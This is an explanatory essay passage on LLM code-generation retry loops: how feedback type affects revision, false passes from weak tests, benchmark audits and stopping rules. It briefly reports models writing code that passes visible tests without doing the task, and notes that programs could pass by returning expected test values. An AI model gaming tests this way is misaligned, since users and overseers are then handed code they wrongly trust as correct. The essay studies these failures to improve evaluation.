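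This procedure never deletes a requirement of the hidden rule, because any case the rule accepts satisfies all of its requirements. Each counterexample removes at least one wrong requirement, so with n variables the learner needs at most 2n + 1 guesses. With only yes-or-no answers, it can need 2ⁿ − 1, because some rules accept only one case and each "no" may eliminate only one of those rules. For ten variables, that is 21 guesses compared with 1,023. If each requirement can involve up to k variables, the bound with counterexamples is (2n + 1)^k.

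Counterexamples don't always help. If the hidden rule accepts exactly one string of n binary digits and the learner has to guess a single string each time, the teacher can return the learner's own guess as the counterexample. The learner then finds out only that the guess was wrong, so it may still need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses.

The value of a failing test likewise depends on how many wrong programs it rules out. The test `median([4,1,3,2])` rules out programs that don't handle lists of even length, but it accepts a program that returns the mean of the list. The test `median([1,2,3,10])` rules out both kinds of program, since the mean is 4 and the median is 2.5. A validator's author can make the feedback more useful just by choosing which failing test to print.

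### Feedback in ordinary language

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to written feedback. The learner gives an answer and receives text about it, but never receives its score. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the problem in enough detail to determine the score and feedback for every answer. It then discards the hypotheses that don't fit the feedback so far.

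They measure difficulty with the *transfer eluder dimension*, which is roughly the number of times the learner can still be surprised. Let ℓ(a, o, η) be a penalty between 0 and 1 for how badly hypothesis η fits feedback o on answer a, and let r_η(a) be the score of a if η is true. At tolerance ε, answer a depends on earlier answers a₁, …, aₙ if the following holds for every pair of hypotheses η and η′:

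```
if    Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − min over η″ of E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η″)] ) ≤ ε²
then  |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε
```

O is the feedback that η′ would produce on aᵢ. In words, if η fits that feedback nearly as well as any hypothesis could, then η and η′ give nearly the same score to the answer a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no answer depends on the ones before it, at some tolerance of at least ε.

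Xu and colleagues apply this to a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. The earlier decimal code is the case where L and S are both ten. If the feedback is only whether the whole solution is right, their bound on the dimension grows as S^L. It grows as S × L if the feedback gives the position of the first wrong step, and as L if it also corrects that step. If the feedback gives the full solution, the bound is constant.

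The guarantees for their learning algorithm require the truth to be among the hypotheses and the learner to know which answers would be right under each one. The learner must also recognise when feedback contradicts a hypothesis. The feedback must be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well, on average, as any other.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the feedback also distinguishes between any two hypotheses that assign different scores, the dimension is no larger than it would be for learning from scores. This guarantees only that, by their measure, the feedback is no worse than scores. The exponential saving in their example comes from feedback that breaks the problem into steps the learner can solve separately. The dimension is also not a lower bound on difficulty, because a learner whose feedback gives the best answer directly can finish in one step even when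 the dimension is infinite.

A language model may not meet the conditions, since it can misread feedback or fail to think of the right hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested their method, HELiX, on Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. HELiX has the model write several hypotheses that fit the feedback, then scores possible moves under each. It earned more reward than a prompt that asked for one line of reasoning and one move. So putting informative feedback in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model uses all of it.

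### A verdict compared with fresh attempts

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, define a counterpart to pass@k that measures how well models use feedback. Seq@K is the probability that a model solves a task within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. The earlier attempts and their feedback normally stay in the prompt, and the loop stops at the first pass. Interpreting a Seq@K score requires knowing what the feedback contained. Yen and colleagues tried bare verdicts, the grader's detailed output and written critiques, using 16 models and seven benchmarks.

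The coding experiments used 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro. In these benchmarks, the model writes a function for a simple problem and then uses it to solve a harder one. The verdict was a sentence saying that the solution had failed the hidden tests and asking for a revision. The detailed feedback showed up to two failed tests, normally with the expected and actual outputs.

| Model and benchmark | Five fresh attempts | Five attempts with verdicts | Five attempts with test details |
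|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MBPP Pro | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval Pro | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MBPP Pro | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, HumanEval Pro | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
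| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Verdicts raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 17 and 26 points over fresh attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 8 to 10. They changed the scores of the other two models by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues conclude that Sonnet can work out why its code failed, which is plausible. But the verdict runs also included the earlier programs in the prompt, and no run included those programs without a verdict, so some of the gain may come from seeing what the model had already tried. In the study of real Python bugs by Ye and colleagues, a notice of failure without the failed attempt made no significant difference.

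Being told only that it had failed was almost no help to the model on a different kind of task, the Domain Knowledge Reasoning (DKR) part of CL-bench. Each DKR task gives the model a role and a set of rules, and a rubric lists the requirements its response must meet. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first response failed and counted how many the best later response met.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
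|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Earlier responses and a verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

These figures pool five models on 30 tasks each. The difference between verdicts and independent retries is well within the margin of error. A critique was no better than a retry unless its writer had seen the rubric. For two of the models, the critiques written with the rubric were also phrased as direct instructions instead of questions. But for the three models that received questions in both cases, the rubric raised the repair rate by 28 to 42 points.

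The difference between coding and DKR probably comes from what the model can discover by rereading its work. A strong model can often find a bug by comparing the program with the problem statement. But a rubric may contain a requirement the model would never have guessed, and rereading the response won't reveal it.

*RefineBench* (2025) supports this explanation. After four rounds of revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to only 31.3% when it had to decide for itself what to improve, but to 75.8% when the prompt included the evaluation criteria. In another experiment, models that received feedback on half of the checklist items fixed those items accurately but struggled with the other half. So a model that follows feedback well may still be poor at finding the same problems itself.

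Models that do equally well without feedback also differ in how well they use it. On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points with five fresh attempts and 51.7 points with test details. When Yen and colleagues used ten tasks to choose a model by pass@5, the chosen model solved 70.8% of the other tasks with test details. Choosing by Seq@3 gave 96.8% at about four fifths of the cost.

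Outside coding, models' gains from four more fresh attempts and their gains from four revisions with detailed feedback had a correlation of −0.08 across 26 pairs of model and benchmark. The interval was wide, from −0.47 to 0.31.

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports a similar difference between models on 32 problems that models often failed. Given error messages and failed tests, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less. These gains are measured against a single attempt, so some of the improvement could come from the extra tries alone.

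### How revisions fail

Even detailed feedback often had no effect. In the coding runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the program that had just failed. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program.

One HumanEval Pro task had a defective prompt. It asked for a function to check several bank accounts but repeated the name of the single-account function, `below_zero`. The tests called `any_account_below_zero`, a name that appeared only in the feedback. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function on the second attempt and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its program unchanged twice. On its fourth attempt it described the mismatch as a copy-paste error in the prompt but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first.

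Other revisions changed the wrong thing. In one task, an assistant that gives advice on side jobs was supposed to decline questions on other topics. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answered, and the feedback was that it should have declined. In each later attempt, GPT-5.2 still argued that painting matters and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

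To find out how common this is, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It judged that 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 44% addressed all of it. These labels are somewhat uncertain, since a second model agreed with 80% of those it checked.

Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. For example, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast under 18 requirements. It failed four on the first attempt, then three, two and one. On the fifth attempt it fixed the last failure but broke the rule against rewriting seriously unethical content. A bare verdict would have been "failed" all five times, without showing the progress or the new mistake.

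Replacing earlier attempts with a summary also lowered success by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 6.1 points on DKR, but it changed the coding scores by less than two points. A summary may leave out details that matter when a response has to meet many requirements at once.

### Is it the facts or just the extra text?

Adding feedback makes a prompt longer and changes its form, which can affect the next attempt even if the feedback contains nothing useful. İşcan (2026) tested for this with a placebo in *Falsification, Not Exposure*. The experiment used three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 model-task pairs for which all eight earlier samples had failed. In each condition, the model could write four more programs. A program counted as a solution only if it passed both the public tests and a set of hidden tests.

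| What the prompt contained besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo text | 11 |
| Failed program | 8 |

The placebo was a list of generic requirements with as many items as the list of failed tests. Real test results helped significantly more than the placebo when the prompt also contained the failed program. But they only offset the harm from including that program, so the model did no better than it would have with blind resampling. Blind resampling also used shorter prompts, about 400 characters compared with nearly 1,500.

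All the prompts with failed code also asked for "a corrected, different solution", so İşcan tested that instruction without the code. The model then solved 23, which is not significantly different from 26. The harm therefore came mainly from the code or the length of the prompt, but the experiment can't separate the two. This fits Gumaan's finding that very small models tend to copy a failed call.

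Blind resampling and the prompt that included code and test results each solved 20 tasks that the other missed. This doesn't necessarily mean they suit different kinds of task, because two runs of the same method would also solve partly different sets when success is this rare.

The advantage over the placebo was also unstable. It reversed in a separate sample of 60, though only a handful were solved in any condition. İşcan later tested 69 cases where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests. Showing the code with test results led to only one more solution than showing it with placebo text. A detailed trace of the program's run did no better. These results are good evidence against showing very small models their own failed code, but weak evidence that the models can learn from the test results.

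### Diagnosis or counterexample

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of feedback for larger models on contest problems. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model called Arbiter to review programs. Arbiter reads the problem and one program, runs its own experiments, and returns a verdict. If it rejects the program, it also returns a written diagnosis and, unless the fault is a compile error, a short Python script that generates an input on which the program should fail. It has no access to the official tests or the reference solution.

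Two other models then revised programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The table gives the highest score out of 100 from up to eight submissions, averaged over nine medium and twelve hard problems. The contest judge returned slightly more than a verdict, adding the number of the first failed test and the score.

| Feedback on the previous program | Qwen3.6-35B, medium | Qwen3.6-35B, hard | GPT-OSS-120B, medium | GPT-OSS-120B, hard |
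|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 16.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Contest judge | 64.7 | 17.4 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and script | 65.9 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 69.0 | 20.1 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| All three from Arbiter | 67.7 | 19.3 | 88.6 | 38.3 |

The diagnosis beat the judge's feedback by about 3 to 4 points in these four columns. It also beat the script in 10 of 12 comparisons, which included easier problems and a limit of one submission. Adding the script to the diagnosis did not consistently help.

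A counterexample may still be useful. The revising model received the source code of a script that would generate an input, but not the correct output for that input. This is harder to use than a unit-test failure that shows expected and actual values. Many of Arbiter's reviews contained no script.

Arbiter's diagnoses often explained the failure. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of them and judged 83% correct. Of the 163 that correctly identified a bug, 54% cited the faulty code and stated what it should do, and another 28% located the cause without giving a fix. Only 7% described just the symptom. One program updated a record before reading the previous owner from it, and Arbiter's diagnosis was that the program should read the owner first. Human explanations helped GPT-4 in much the same way in a study by Olausson and colleagues.

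Deng and colleagues also tried Arbiter on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385 points with Arbiter's feedback and 335 with the judge's. The gold-medal threshold was 361. Much of the difference may come from extra sampling. Arbiter's reviews didn't count as submissions, so its loop could start from 50 programs for each part of a problem it worked on. The judge's loop started from ten programs per problem and used a submission for each round of feedback.

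### Correcting the output without explaining the failure

A loop that passes on its seventh try corrects the output but doesn't show why the first six tries failed. They may have contained six different mistakes. Comparing the seventh program with the sixth usually doesn't help under resampling, because each is written from scratch. The two differ in many places, and any of those differences could explain why the seventh passed.

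A revision that passes after changing one line is better evidence of what went wrong than a new sample that passes, because that change made the failing test pass. But it can still suggest the wrong explanation, as when a median function passes by returning the mean of the whole list.

You can test an explanation by using it to predict other results. If the function omits the even case, it should fail on even-length lists whose two middle values differ and pass on odd-length lists. Deng and colleagues used a similar check on Arbiter. Among programs that compiled, the input Arbiter generated broke the program for 71.6% of correct diagnoses, compared with 10.3% of incorrect or vacuous ones.

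A user who needs one working program can reasonably stop at the seventh try. The cause of the failures matters more if they are likely to happen again. With the defective bank-account prompt, a model might eventually guess the name that the tests call, and the loop would return a correct program, but the prompt would still have the same defect for the next person who used it.

When a strong model revises successfully after being told only that it failed, it may have worked out why. The output doesn't prove this, particularly when the prompt asks for code alone, as it did in the coding runs by Yen and colleagues, because the model may instead have tried a different approach that happened to avoid the bug.

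### Does rich feedback give away the answer?

Any loop can succeed if the feedback contains the solution, and test details come close to that when the same tests decide the score. In the coding runs by Yen and colleagues, the feedback could include up to eight failed tests over four failures. A program that simply returned the expected values would pass those tests, though the feedback included an instruction not to do this. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure success with part of the grading information available, so Sonnet's 97.5% on HumanEval Pro isn't comparable to a score obtained without that information.

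Some of that information should arguably have been in the prompt. In 15 of the 100 original coding tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named. Yen and colleagues excluded these tasks from the comparison, but they note that other defects may remain. Sonnet's jump from 35.8% with fresh attempts to 97.5% with test details suggests that the remaining prompts also left out things the tests required. Feedback that supplies a missing requirement is useful, but the resulting improvement reflects gaps in the prompt as much as the model's ability.

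Hidden tests can show whether a model has merely fitted its program to the feedback. In İşcan's experiment, the prompt with code and test results produced a program that passed the public tests in 35 cases, and in 26 of those a program also passed the hidden tests. For blind resampling, it was 26 of 42. Seeing some of the public tests therefore didn't make solutions less likely to pass the hidden ones, though the samples are small and the models may have been too weak to exploit what they saw.

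Arbiter never saw the official tests, so it couldn't leak them. But a capable reviewer can still do much of the solver's work, and more than half of Arbiter's correct bug diagnoses included the fix. The final score then reflects both models. That is fine for someone who wants a working program, but crediting the result to the solver alone would be misleading.

Restricting feedback to pass/fail verdicts slows the rate at which information about the tests leaks, but doesn't stop it. In the code-guessing example, 1,024 verdicts are always enough to find the hidden code if you never repeat a guess. Tests that will judge the final result therefore shouldn't also decide when the loop stops, even if the model sees only "failed".

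## What happens when a wrong answer passes the check?

A retry loop stops and returns the first attempt its validator accepts. If the validator's tests miss a bug, the loop can return a wrong answer, which is called a false pass.

Suppose someone removes the even-length test from the median task and leaves only `median([3,1,2])`, which should return 2. The program that omits the even case passes, and the program that returns the mean also passes because the mean of 3, 1 and 2 is 2. In the invented numbers from earlier, 20% of the model's attempts are correct, 60% omit the even case and 20% return the mean. All of them pass, so the loop stops after one try and returns a correct program 20% of the time, as it would with no tests.

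Adding one more test helps by an amount that depends on which wrong programs it rejects.

| Test added to `median([3,1,2])` | Wrong programs that still pass | Correct share of what the loop returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both kinds | 20% |
| `median([1,2,9])` | Those that omit the even case | 25% |
| `median([4,1,3,2])` | Those that return the mean | 50% |
| `median([1,2,3,10])` | Neither kind | 100% |

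Allowing more tries changes none of these figures.

### The limit on a single task

Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and e the chance that it is a false pass. An attempt passes with probability c + e, and resampling keeps the odds between passing programs, so within k tries

```
P(returns a correct program) = c/(c + e) × (1 − (1 − c − e)^k)
P(returns a false pass)      = e/(c + e) × (1 − (1 − c − e)^k)
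```

The first factor, c/(c + e), is the probability that an accepted program is correct, and it doesn't depend on the number of tries, k. The second factor is the probability that the loop returns any program, and it rises towards 1 as k grows.

Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 6% of wrong ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, its false passes make up 0.9 × 0.06 = 5.4% of attempts, so resampling can raise its accuracy to at most 0.1/0.154, or 65%. For a model that is right 60% of the time, false passes make up 2.4% of attempts and the limit is 96%. A third model that is right 80% of the time in a single try, without tests, is more accurate than the first model however many times the first resamples. The first model could match it only if the tests passed fewer than 2.8% of wrong programs.

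The odds that an attempt by the weaker model is correct are 1 to 9. Passing a suite that accepts 6% of wrong programs multiplies those odds by 1/0.06, or about 17. This happens only once, however many attempts are made, because each new attempt starts again at 1 to 9.

A validator can also make the opposite error and reject a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the loop can then draw more samples until a correct one passes. This leaves the limit unchanged only if the validator never accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise, false rejections lower the limit because they reduce c but not e. If the suite above also rejected half of the weaker model's correct programs, the model's limit would fall from 65% to 48%.

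### Measuring the limit

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass real tests. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as validators, and determined correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are much larger test suites for the same problems. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite counted as a false pass.

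Most of the wrong programs that passed contained ordinary mistakes. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also converted them to whole numbers, but no test included a fraction. Another program sorted number words correctly but dropped duplicates.

The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited resampling against those tests, several models would remain less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and write more fragile programs. They may be right, but the formula gives the same pattern even if the tests pass an equal share of every model's wrong programs, as in the example with 6%.

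Poor tests on particular tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The extended tests had faults too. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. Most of these failures came from a bug in the code that compared large numbers.

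### Why later passes are less trustworthy

On a single task, an answer that passes on the fiftieth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Across many tasks, later passes are less likely to be correct, because the loop solves the easy tasks early and spends its later tries on hard ones, where c is low and e is high.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard tasks. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following chances for runs that reach each try.

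| Try | Correct pass | False pass | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 42% |
| 4 | 13% | 22% | 38% |

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, a third try does more harm than good, so the best limit is two tries. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one. If it does more than about five times as much, even the first try isn't worth making. The calculation ignores the computation each try uses, so these limits come entirely from the harm done by wrong programs.

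Stroebl and colleagues' experiment on real samples gave similar results. They scored a correct program as 1, an unsolved task as 0 and a false pass as a loss of up to 8, then averaged over 1,000 random orderings of each model's 200 samples. With a loss of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At lower losses, the best number varied a lot. False passes rose steeply with the number of tries for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

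The right loss for a wrong program depends on how the program is used. A programmer who reads every result before using it wastes a few minutes on a wrong one, but a loss of 8 may be far too small for a program that handles passwords and that nobody reads.

### The precedent in program repair

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a repair system, made random edits to faulty C programs, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and kept edits that passed the tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs.

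Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch produced the right outputs even on the tests used for the repair, because the scripts that ran those tests had errors. Some scripts did not check the output at all. Of the other 18 bugs, GenProg had correctly fixed 2. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality, which removes a crash but also removes what the code was meant to do. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

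In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured the same weakness with held-out tests. They gave each student program two independent test suites, let repair tools use one, and scored the repaired program on the other. The tools were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests passed. On programs that already passed most tests, they were as likely to break something as to fix it. Patches got better as the repair suite covered more of the program. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests, and did no better than the tools.

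A language model is a much better generator than random edits, so c is far higher now. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it. GenProg's results show how bad the outcome can be when c is close to zero and the tests are weak.

### What current models get past the tests

Stroebl and colleagues studied models that are now old, and no one seems to have repeated their experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from human reviews of patches that passed and from benchmarks with stricter checks.

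In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches from five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and didn't know who had written any of the patches. They approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much reviewers vary. With that variation accounted for, they would still have rejected roughly half of the models' passing patches.

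Maintainers rejected some of these patches for bugs or for breaking other code, and others for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A patch rejected only for style or conventions is still correct if "correct" means that the program behaves properly, so not every rejected patch was a false pass. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to review, whereas a human contributor could. The comparison still matters for a retry loop, because the loop would have stopped at these patches and returned them as finished.

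Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 in this sample, but its code quality was substantially lower than that of Anthropic's models.

Lu, Pan and colleagues at the coding company Cognition designed a benchmark around this gap, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). Maintainers write the grading criteria for their own projects. Some criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that would stop a merge, and a patch that fails one scores zero. Before a task is added, its author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the checks. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the checks wrongly reject it.

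That procedure directly targets e and false rejections, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. The announcement cites an 81% reduction once for false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro and once for misclassifications of both kinds, and Cognition keeps the tasks private. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, labels the next version "Not enough info".

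Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of them concern what the company calls thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, a patch has to fix both. In professional code, fixing only the reported place is the same kind of mistake as writing a median function that handles only odd-length lists.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
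|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The models that did worse on version 1.1 lost far more. This would be expected if weaker models depended more on lenient checks, as Stroebl and colleagues found. But the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and harder tasks alone could produce the same pattern. The scores are weighted averages of many criteria, so we can't calculate a false-pass rate from them.

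Even code that humans have accepted can be wrong. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, often because the review found an edge case that the merged code missed. In one project, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code.

### Auditing the tests

SWE-bench Verified, which supplied the issues for METR's study and several others in earlier sections, was meant to have good tests, and software developers had checked each of its 500 problems for fairness. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*).

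OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

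Nearly all of these faults make tests reject correct work. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a valid fix can fail before any test of its behaviour runs. A resampling loop could draw thousands of good fixes for this problem and discard them all. Another problem describes only one of the three bugs that the original patch fixed, but its tests check all three.

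The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding false passes, which are most likely on problems that a model appears to solve. OpenAI did not review the other 362 problems. METR's reviewers examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

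A model may also pass the tests by using memorized information about the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter name, `edit_only`, from memory of a later version's release notes. The patch did what the tests required, but the model couldn't rely on such memory in a project whose history it had never seen. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

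OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. This audit did look for weak tests. On 9.4% of the tasks, the most common problem human reviewers cited was tests that let incomplete fixes through. The figure was 4.1% for a pipeline of AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, and this was the largest disagreement between the two groups. Agents can quickly run a test to see whether it fails, but they seem to find it harder to notice what no test covers.

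These audits are about leaderboards, but a retry loop on the same tasks would have all the same faults. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail, including the hidden requirements that tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset. A team that runs retry loops on its own code could keep a similar record with fairly little effort by having someone read a random sample of accepted programs each month.

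### More tests, and who writes them

Adding tests raises the limit only if the new tests catch wrong programs that the old ones accepted. Suppose two checks each pass 20% of wrong programs. If their errors are independent, both pass only 4%. In general, with f₁ and f₂ as the two rates,

```
P(both pass a wrong program) = f₁ × f₂ + D
```

where D measures how far the checks make the same mistakes. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured this overlap for language models judging code. Two Qwen models of different sizes tended to approve the same wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.64, though the interval ran from 0.10 to 0.94. At that correlation, two judges that each pass 20% of wrong programs jointly pass about 14%. The second judge would remove less than a third of the errors.

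Using a judge from a different family made the mistakes nearly independent, but that didn't make up for the poor accuracy of the judge, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. When Gao and colleagues set each judge to accept its top 70% of programs, 24.0% of the programs DeepSeek accepted were wrong, compared with 4.1% for the larger Qwen model.

The same applies to tests that a model writes. If a model's program doesn't handle lists of even length, its tests may well leave them out too. Writing the tests in a separate session, from the task description alone, removes one cause of shared errors, but an unclear description can still lead to the same mistake in both. Stroebl and colleagues studied only human-written tests and expected model-written ones to also reject some correct programs.

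Benchmark designers filter model-written tests by running them on programs they already know to be working or broken. FrontierCode runs an agent's new tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. In ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark, an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, another agent with access to the source code wrote the tests for the benchmark's 200 projects, and every test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy.

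Both filters remove tests that check nothing, but they can let weak tests through. The test `median([3,1,2])` passes on a correct function and fails on a dummy that returns nothing, but it also passes on both of our wrong programs. A stronger filter would replace the dummy with plausible wrong programs, which a resampling loop already produces in large numbers as rejected attempts.

When a trusted but slow program already does the same task, tests are very easy to produce. A script can generate thousands of random lists, run the new program and the trusted one on them, and compare the results. A few random lists of even length would catch either median bug. Most new software has no such program to compare against.

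Hidden tests measure how many accepted programs are false passes, as long as they don't also decide when the loop stops. Visible tests also give a model a direct target, and some models will write code that passes them without doing the task, as the next section discusses.

### Stopping rules for revision

A revision loop can also end with a wrong program because the model revises a correct one and breaks it. Gao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, revise faulty programs for 30 HumanEval tasks three times each, whether or not an earlier revision had worked. With accurate test reports in the prompt, 82.0% of runs had a correct program after one revision but only 67.3% after two, although 84.7% had produced a correct program at some point by then.

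They then replayed 900 such runs under different stopping rules. A program counted as correct if it passed the visible tests and two sets of tests that the model never saw. One of those sets also served as a possible stopping check.

| What has to approve the program | Runs with an accepted program | Wrong share of accepted programs | Runs ending in a correct accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
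| The model and the visible tests | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| The model and the unseen tests | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |
| A larger Qwen model | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The unseen tests alone | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |

Adding the visible tests removed most of the errors and produced more correct results, because runs that would have stopped at a wrong program continued and fixed it. The zero error counts deserve less weight because the unseen tests were part of the definition of correctness. Both unseen sets also came from the same collection, so a bug missed by one could easily be missed by the other. With only 30 tasks, finding no errors is consistent with a true error rate as high as 9.5%.

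When should a loop leave a program alone? Let α be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program, β the chance that it breaks a correct one, and q the chance that the current program is correct. One more revision changes the expected chance of correctness by

```
(1 − q)α − qβ
```

which is negative when q is above α/(α + β). In a separate test from fixed starting points, the same 7B model repaired 113 of 135 wrong programs and broke 5 of 135 correct ones, which puts the threshold at about 96%. Programs that the model and the visible tests had both approved were correct 97.6% of the time, so stopping there was right. The real threshold for such programs is probably lower, since the repairs were of programs with a visible failure to work on. A wrong program that passes every visible test gives the model no such clue.

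A test report is also safe to use only with the version of the program it describes. Gao and colleagues gave a 14B model correct programs with failure reports from earlier, wrong versions. The model broke 34 of 135 programs, compared with 4 when the reports were current. In one task, an old report led the 7B model to change a cipher's shift from the correct 4 back to the faulty 12 in all five runs, although every line of the report was true of the earlier version.

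One remedy is to guard the loop by saving the last version that passed, accepting a new one only if it also passes, and discarding old reports. Gao and colleagues tested this in 540 new runs. The guarded loop kept all 135 correct starting programs correct, while the unguarded loop kept 122. But the guarded loop repaired 93 wrong starting programs, compared with 100 for the unguarded loop. Overall, it finished with slightly fewer correct accepted programs, 211 compared with 219, and missed the target the team had set in advance. A guard that rejects every imperfect version can prevent repairs that require going through a partly fixed program.

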